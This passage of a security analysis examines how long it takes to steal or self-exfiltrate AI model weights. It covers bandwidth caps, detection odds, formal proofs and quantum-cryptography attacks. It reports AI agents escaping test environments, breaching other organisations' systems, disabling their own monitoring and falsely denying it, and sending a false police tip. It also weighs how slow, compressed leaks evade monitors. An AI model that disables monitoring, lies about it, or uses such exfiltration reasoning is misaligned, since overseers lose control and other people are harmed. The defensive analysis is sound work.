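The slow cable at the customer service site limits how fast that copy can be stolen, but the floor is still only 27 minutes because an attacker can take the training site's copy instead. Limiting the transfer speed at the training site as well would raise the floor only to 67 minutes, because the partner's copy would then be the quickest to steal. Deleting an unneeded copy may help more than further slowing the theft of the best-protected one.

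Sharing a model can remove the limit. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week. After that, anyone could download them regardless of any cap at Meta.

Recent intrusions by AI agents have gone through outside systems too. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to users of other services. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours but reached no model weights.

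Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers pass their security requirements on to subcontractors and investigate suppliers up to five steps removed. This is sensible, but the resulting list of connections may be incomplete, and even a complete list would not rule out smuggled drives or distillation.

### Getting the limit raised

Operators sometimes have good reasons to raise a limit, such as moving a new model to another site or repairing a fault. An attacker can wait for such an exception or create a reason for one. If the permitted rate r changes over time, the copy is complete at the earliest time t for which

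∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds ≥ S

The breach is complete only when the total data sent reaches the size of the file. One hour at 10 Gbit/s carries 4.5 TB, which is as much as 42 days at 10 Mbit/s and enough for two copies of the example model. If a developer lifts its bandwidth cap for an hour of maintenance each month, the minimum breach time therefore depends on when maintenance is scheduled, and an attacker may be able to change the date.

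Moving large files on encrypted disks, as Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires, reduces the need for such exceptions.

Replacing a limit takes time too. If the change takes c and the new rate is r′, this route has a floor of

c + S/r′

Suppose a technician needs three hours to install equipment that raises a link's speed from 10 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s. Installing it and transferring the 2 TB would take about three and a half hours in total, instead of 18.5 days. If someone could make the same change from a keyboard, the time it takes, c, would be close to zero. Resetting a phone's count of wrong guesses removes a limit in a similar way.

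People may also remove a safeguard simply because it is in the way. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the claim, which the US Air Force has denied, that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. AI agents now do some of the work in which safeguards are removed this way. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how two agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and how one of them then falsely denied doing so.

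A limit may already be invalid when the hardware is delivered. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They recommend testing a sample of AI chips and inspecting critical hardware, for example with X-rays. These checks reduce the risk but cannot prove that a device has no unknown behaviour.

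### Whether a proof can settle the matter

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, think that people can do better than searching for weaknesses one by one. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what mathematics or physics forbids, so the dangerous actions should be provably impossible. In their proposal:

1. People write an exact specification of what a system must never do.
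2. An AI designs the system and produces a mathematical proof that the design meets the specification.
3. A simple program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because finding a proof is hard but checking one is easy. One existing checker has about 300 lines of code.
4. Secure hardware refuses to act unless the proof is valid.

The hardware would control things like AI chips, drones and machines that make DNA. It would also take some decisions away from people whom an AI could bribe or deceive. In the online discussion *provably safe ai*, Omohundro calls mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only two absolute guarantees.

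They also argue that proofs are necessary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. This argument is correct for an exact description of a finite machine, but failing to find a proof is weak evidence that none exists, since the shortest proof may be far too long to discover.

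Critics mostly accept the mathematics but question whether it describes real devices. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of computer memory. A proof based on the circuit diagram might show that a program cannot change a particular memory cell. But in real chips, heavy activity in neighbouring cells can disturb that cell electrically, so the proof would apply only to a chip without this flaw. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that even with a proof, somebody still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough.

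Omohundro replies in another discussion, *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, that physicists have a complete account of the basic laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. One commenter answers that these models are approximations for particular purposes, and that engineers build in large margins to suppress effects they cannot model. The commenter's point seems more relevant to security, because an attacker can push a device outside the conditions where its model holds.

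Another participant argues that it is feasible to prove a program never writes outside its own memory, but that proving it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server would require a description of every system it might affect. Proving that a cable carries at most 10 Mbit/s resembles the easier task, while proving that no other path leads out of the building resembles the harder one.

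Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge some of these gaps, listing reliable sensors, proofs of tamper detection, and limits on the error in physical models as unsolved problems. Their argument is therefore a good reason to prove whatever one can about a limit, but it doesn't show that an entire building can be proven secure.

### The test case of quantum key distribution

Engineers have already tried to base security on physical law. Quantum key distribution lets two people create a shared secret key by sending particles of light, called photons. The best-known version works as follows:

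1. The sender encodes each random bit in one photon, using one of two settings chosen at random.
2. The receiver measures each photon, also choosing between the two settings at random.
3. They announce their settings, but not the bits, and keep only the cases in which the settings matched.
4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits. Too many differences mean that somebody may have interfered.

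An eavesdropper cannot copy an unknown photon perfectly. One who measures every photon and sends on a replacement will choose the wrong setting half the time, and each wrong choice gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the compared bits will differ. However intelligent the eavesdropper is, the chance that n compared bits all match is (3/4)ⁿ, or about 1 in 3 trillion for 100 bits.

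*Security in quantum cryptography* (Portmann and Renner, 2021) states that the security of quantum cryptography relies entirely on the laws of quantum mechanics. Ordinary encryption usually relies on certain calculations being difficult, and the discoveries of 2026 show how suddenly that can change. If physical law alone were enough to protect a quantum key, its breach time would be infinite.

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, showed that bright light could take control of the detectors in two commercial systems and make them register whatever an eavesdropper chose. The eavesdropper would then have the whole key without causing the errors that normally reveal an attack. The researchers demonstrated control of the detectors but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for these systems. The attack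 violated no law of physics, because it relied on the real detectors behaving differently from those described in the security proofs.

One manufacturer, ID Quantique, added countermeasures, and the other had discontinued the model. Lydersen and colleagues saw the discovery as a sign that the technology was maturing, since ordinary encryption had been through similar attacks. They wanted engineers to fix the large flaws and account for the remaining ones in the security proofs, but said they did not yet know how to design a detector that nobody could hack.

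Later designs require less trust in the equipment. In one type, an untrusted station in the middle makes the measurements, so faulty detectors cannot give away the key. Another type, called device-independent, treats the equipment at each end as a sealed box. The users put random questions to the two boxes, which cannot communicate, and score the pairs of answers. Boxes with answers set in advance for each question can win at most 75% of the rounds, while boxes that use linked quantum particles can win about 85%. A score well above 75% therefore shows that the answers were not all fixed beforehand, whoever made the boxes. In 2022, David Nadlinger and colleagues produced 95,628 key bits this way in about eight hours, with the two ends two metres apart.

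These designs still need random questions and rooms that do not leak. Scarani and Kurtsiefer (2009), in *The black paper of quantum cryptography*, had already noted that physics does not stop anyone from reading a detector's results, and that the claim of "security based only on the laws of physics" was therefore an overstatement.

Bernstein (2018) argues in *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* that a real guarantee would state the laws of physics, describe everything the two users physically do, and derive the secrecy of the key. The published proofs leave much of the equipment abstract and assume that nobody observes certain secret choices. But the equipment handles those choices as electrical signals, which affect their surroundings. Shielding weakens and scrambles the effect but does not isolate the equipment perfectly. Bernstein therefore suggests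 that perhaps no physical device satisfies the assumptions exactly, and his objection also applies to the device-independent designs.

Bernstein admits that he has no experimental evidence that anyone could recover a key from such faint traces. Shannon's limit on noisy channels suggests how hard it might be. If 10⁻²⁴ watts reach a receiver whose only noise is thermal noise at room temperature, it can pick up at most about 31 bits a day. But this limit applies to each receiver, and physics does not limit how many receivers an attacker can buy. An attacker who collects a thousand times as much power could get up to a thousand times as many bits. Bernstein therefore recommends that designers estimate what an attack would cost and try to raise that cost, rather than claim that it is impossible.

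### Simple limits with fewer assumptions

Quantum key distribution is a demanding test because the light source, detectors, random choices and electronics must all behave as the proof assumes. A slow cable has far fewer ways to fail. Suppose each assumption behind a design has an independent 99% chance of being true. A design with 20 assumptions would have an 82% chance of being sound, and one with three would have a 97% chance.

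A passive component, which has no software and needs no power, also tends to fail less badly than a software control. If a filter on a copper cable passes a 1 MHz band and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of about 10 Mbit/s. At that rate, sending 2 TB takes 18.5 days. An intruder who somehow made the signal another 1,000 times stronger would only double the capacity, so the transfer would still take about nine days. Deleting a firewall rule can cut the delay to minutes. Real filters let some signal through outside their band, so an engineer would have to test the cable with the strongest transmitter an intruder could use.

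The job is also simple enough to repeat with several limiters. Redwood Research suggests that because the upload cable does so little, a developer might build many of the systems around it from scratch. If data must pass through two limiters, each with an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw, both fail in 1 of 400 cases. But if there is also a 2% chance of a flaw common to both, the total risk is about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the common flaw. A third limiter of the same design would hardly help, but one from another manufacturer that works on a different principle might.

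## Whether defenders can use the time

Even a slow cable that works perfectly gives no protection if nobody notices the theft before it ends. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who help design security for US nuclear sites, count only the delay that comes after detection. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* sets out the method. The rule is Schwartau's inequality rearranged, since the delay left after the alarm must exceed the time defenders need to react.

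### Counting from the alarm

Suppose that an intruder wants to take a disk from a vault:

| Step | Time needed | Time left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| Cross the yard | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Force the building door | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Force the vault door | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Take the disk and leave | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

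The break-in takes 16 minutes, but the guards can use only the part that follows the first alarm. An alarm on the building door gives them 14 minutes. If the first alarm comes from a motion detector inside the vault, they have only two minutes, and the ten minutes it took to get through the vault door don't help them.

Thiergart and colleagues take their limits on alarm response from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms that hold their most sensitive material. The limits are 5 minutes for material out in the open and 15 minutes for material in approved containers. In the example, guards who take 5 minutes can still succeed if the alarm sounds when the intruder starts on the vault door. Guards who take 15 minutes need an alarm at the fence, which leaves them only a minute to spare.

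Sensors also miss things. Suppose that the fence sensor notices half of all intruders, the one on the building door 80% and the motion detector 99%. For the five-minute guards, the first two sensors are early enough, so the chance of a timely alarm is

1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%

For the 15-minute guards, it is 50%, because only the fence sensor is early enough. The motion detector is the most reliable of the three but adds nothing in either case. An equally reliable sensor on the outside of the vault door, triggered when the drilling starts, would raise the first figure to 99.9% and leave the second at 50%. The draft SL5 standard recommends fences and controlled areas around the protected rooms so that someone is more likely to notice an intruder before they reach the rooms.

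A more intelligent intruder with the same drill doesn't get through the vault door any faster, but may be better at evading the fence sensor. Defenders would then be less likely to detect the intrusion in time to use the delay the door provides.

The same reasoning gives the latest moment at which it is still useful to notice a theft over a capped cable. Suppose that defenders need a day to confirm an alarm and disconnect the site, and that the trillion-parameter model can leave at no more than 10 Mbit/s:

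| Bits per parameter | Copying time | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.5 days | After 17.5 days |
| 4 | 4.6 days | After 3.6 days |
| 1.15 | 32 hours | After 8 hours |

Compressing the file from 16 bits to 1.15 cuts the copying time 14-fold, but it cuts the time defenders have to notice the copying more than 50-fold, because they still need a day to react. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by reacting faster. A switch that automatically disconnects the cable when a meter passes its limit would take seconds, but false alarms would interrupt the service and an attacker could trigger them deliberately.

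Rules that require two people to approve an action can also slow the response. The US catalogue of security controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on tells organisations to consider this risk where safety depends on an immediate response. A site could let any one person disconnect the cable but require two to reconnect it.

If a theft is interrupted, the thief keeps the data already copied. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, which is probably right. But a thief who has 90% of the file when the connection goes down needs less than two more days at 10 Mbit/s to get the rest. The floor on breach time is therefore lower for the next attempt, unless the developer changes or replaces the weights.

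### The odds of staying hidden

A slow leak may never produce a clear alarm. Brown and colleagues therefore treat detection as a matter of chance. If defenders have a probability p of noticing the leak on any given day, the chance that it stays hidden for T days is

(1 − p)^T

The paper assumes that the chance of detecting a leak on any given day, p, is 0.1%, so a leak would last 1,000 days on average before anyone noticed. An attacker who hides an uncompressed model in text would need 6,000 days to transfer it and would have a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. With 32-fold compression, the transfer would take 188 days and the chance would rise to 83%.

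The value of p matters as much as the duration. Brown and colleagues call it highly situational and offer no measurement, only the assumption that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it fairly low. The table shows the chance of staying hidden for other values:

| Daily chance of detection | 6,000 days (uncompressed) | 430 days (1.15 bits per parameter) | 188 days (0.5 bits per parameter) |
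|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically zero | 1.3% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 65% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 55% | 96% | 98% |

An attacker who is ten times better at avoiding notice moves down one row. The longest theft still takes 6,000 days, but the chance of completing it rises from 0.25% to 55%. Intelligence can therefore greatly improve the odds of going unnoticed through a delay that it cannot shorten.

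Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores the possibility that heavier activity is easier to detect. Suppose that p is proportional to r^a, where r is the rate of the leak and a describes how sharply detection responds to it. For a file of size S, the leak lasts S/r days, so the chance of staying hidden is roughly

e^(−c × S × r^(a−1))

for some constant c. If a is 1, the rate drops out. A thief who doubles the speed halves the number of days but doubles the risk on each, and gains nothing. The table shows what doubling the speed does to the 6,000-day theft:

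| How detection responds to the rate | Chance of staying hidden at double speed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | 5% |
| In proportion (a = 1) | 0.25% |
| With its square (a = 2) | 0.0006% |

In the last case, the thief is more likely to succeed by slowing down. At half speed, the theft takes 12,000 days but has a 5% chance of success. Monitoring that reacts strongly to large transfers pushes attackers towards slow ones, which a patient attacker may accept. Compression helps the thief in all three cases because it reduces S. It also takes a lot of computing on the developer's own servers, which defenders might notice. Brown and colleagues leave out this risk as well.

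The formula also treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief. In practice, a monitoring system that can't detect a particular method on the first day probably can't detect it on the thousandth either. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker has found such a blind spot, the chance of completing the 6,000-day theft is about 5.2% instead of 0.25%, and further delay can't bring it below 5% unless someone improves the monitoring.

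### How long real intruders go unnoticed

Google's security company Mandiant publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to detection, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cyber espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intruders using a malicious program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in the overall median to attackers who stay on devices at the edge of a network, which often lack the usual monitoring.

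If the daily chance of detection, p, were constant, a median of 14 days would imply a p of about 4.8%, and a median of 122 days about 0.57%. Both are well above the 0.1% that Brown and colleagues assume. At 0.57%, the 188-day theft would stay hidden 34% of the time instead of 83%. But these medians include only detected intrusions, so they probably overstate p, especially for the most capable attackers.

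The figures also show that relying on people to notice a break-in is demanding. If copying the model at 10 Mbit/s began on the day of the break-in, it would finish four and a half days after the overall median for detection, but more than a hundred days before the median for espionage. Making the copying last 122 days, the espionage median, would require a cap of about 1.5 Mbit/s, and defenders would still miss about half of the spies. An AI developer that watches one narrow cable should do better than the average victim, since victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024.

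The early steps of an intrusion now happen very fast. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to other parts of the network, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data out within four minutes of gaining access. Kutscher looks at intrusions where one criminal group breaks in and then hands its access to another. The median time before the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools in advance.

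Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have some interest in making them sound alarming. Still, a team that takes an hour to look at an alert will usually be too late to stop an intruder from spreading. Kutscher says that most successful break-ins in 2025 came from ordinary human and organisational failures rather than AI, so these speeds don't show how fast a very capable agent would be. A physical floor on the last step would give defenders time to act even if they had been too slow at every earlier step.

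### Agents whose actions came to light late

In 2026, AI developers repeatedly learned what their own agents had done only weeks or months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a Medicare statistics site run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

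| Stage | Date completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 4 days |

The first delay was in detection, as OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The second was in reporting, and better monitoring would not have shortened it. OpenAI then emailed its warning to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The Australian Prime Minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and concedes that it should have handled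 its response better.

Which of these delays matters depends on who has to act. A developer that detects the theft of its own weights can stop it by cutting its own cable, without telling anyone. But when an agent harms somebody else, the victim may not start responding until the developer's report arrives. Services Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least the last 30 of those days. During that time, any other attacker who found the same weakness could have used it.

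Slow detection seems to have caused most of the delay in reporting an incident in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident. If that is right, it told the police less than three weeks after the discovery.

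Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists incidents in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website as one of four types of unintended action. The company considers the practical impact of the cases it found to be minimal. But sending a tip through such a form takes seconds, so even defenders who noticed within an hour would have been too late to prevent it.

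A search can also miss an incident that is in the records. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

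These cases may not be typical of an attack on model weights. Watching the traffic on one cable is easier than searching hundreds of millions of transcripts for anything unusual. But the developers in these cases still had the transcripts, and an intruder who could delete or alter such records might stay hidden for longer. Some organisations also delete their own records. Kutscher notes that a victim who keeps logs for the usual 90 days has no record of how a 400-day intrusion began.

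### When a delay outlasts the value of the model

A delay can defeat a thief without anyone noticing the theft if the stolen model is out of date by the time the copy is complete. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish fast leaks, which finish before people can intervene, intermediate ones that last days or weeks, and slow ones that last months or years. The boundaries depend on the defenders' response time and on L, the time until the stolen model no longer gives the thief an advantage:

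| Speed of the leak | Copying time | What can still protect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Shorter than the response time | An automatic cut-off |
| Intermediate | Between the response time and L | People who notice and react |
| Slow | Longer than L | The model's loss of value |

One way to estimate L is to measure how long it takes before anyone can download an equally good model for free. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models that the public could use. If a stolen model's advantage shrank evenly to zero over 90 days, a thief who needed 18.5 days to copy it would keep about 79% of the advantage, and one who needed 188 days would keep none.

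With an L of 90 days, there may be no leaks in the intermediate range. If defenders take 122 days to notice a spy, any theft quick enough to be worthwhile will be over before they respond. If they take 14 days, they can stop thefts that would take between two weeks and three months. Faster detection is therefore more valuable as the gap between closed and downloadable models narrows, because the alternative is to slow the copying until it takes longer than L. For the 2 TB model, that would require a cap of about 2 Mbit/s, or 0.5 Mbit/s if the thief needs only 4 bits per parameter, but a service that writes a trillion tokens a day needs about 18 Mbit/s. Checking that the answers are genuine could still make a hidden theft last about 190 days, though it could not slow an open theft that much.

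The three-month gap is also an average over many tests. Downloadable models are much further behind on some tasks, such as rebuilding entire programs, so a thief interested in those tasks would have longer before an equivalent was free to download. Raschka's figure compares models that are already on the market. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a thief who starts on the first day has about nine months before an equivalent is free. The gap could also widen if developers got better at preventing distillation and theft.

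A stolen model still works after competitors catch up, though it no longer gives a company a commercial lead or puts a government ahead of its rivals. If the worry is that criminals could use the model to do harm, the arrival of an equally capable free model removes the reason to steal it but doesn't make the harm less likely. In that case, delaying the theft gives society a few months to prepare.

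The loss of value helps defenders even less against a model that copies itself out of the data centre. Such a model gains the ability to run where its developer can't switch it off, and it keeps that ability when a better model comes out. A copy that is six months out of date could still earn money, rent computers and make more copies of itself. Defenders would have newer models, which might help them find it. But for this kind of escape, a leak that takes 188 days could be nearly as serious as one that takes 18.

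A developer can make a slow escape impossible by erasing the model before the transfer is complete. If it keeps each model for at most two years, a leak that needs 6,000 days cannot succeed, whoever is behind it and even if nobody notices. For a 2 TB model, the developer would have to cap the connection below about 250 kbit/s to guarantee this against an attacker who controls all of it, and proportionally lower if the attacker can compress the copy. The developer could still keep old models on disconnected disks, but it must erase every connected copy, including backups. The next model also must not reuse most of the same weights. If it does, the pieces that have already leaked may still be useful, and the attacker can continue copying from the new model.
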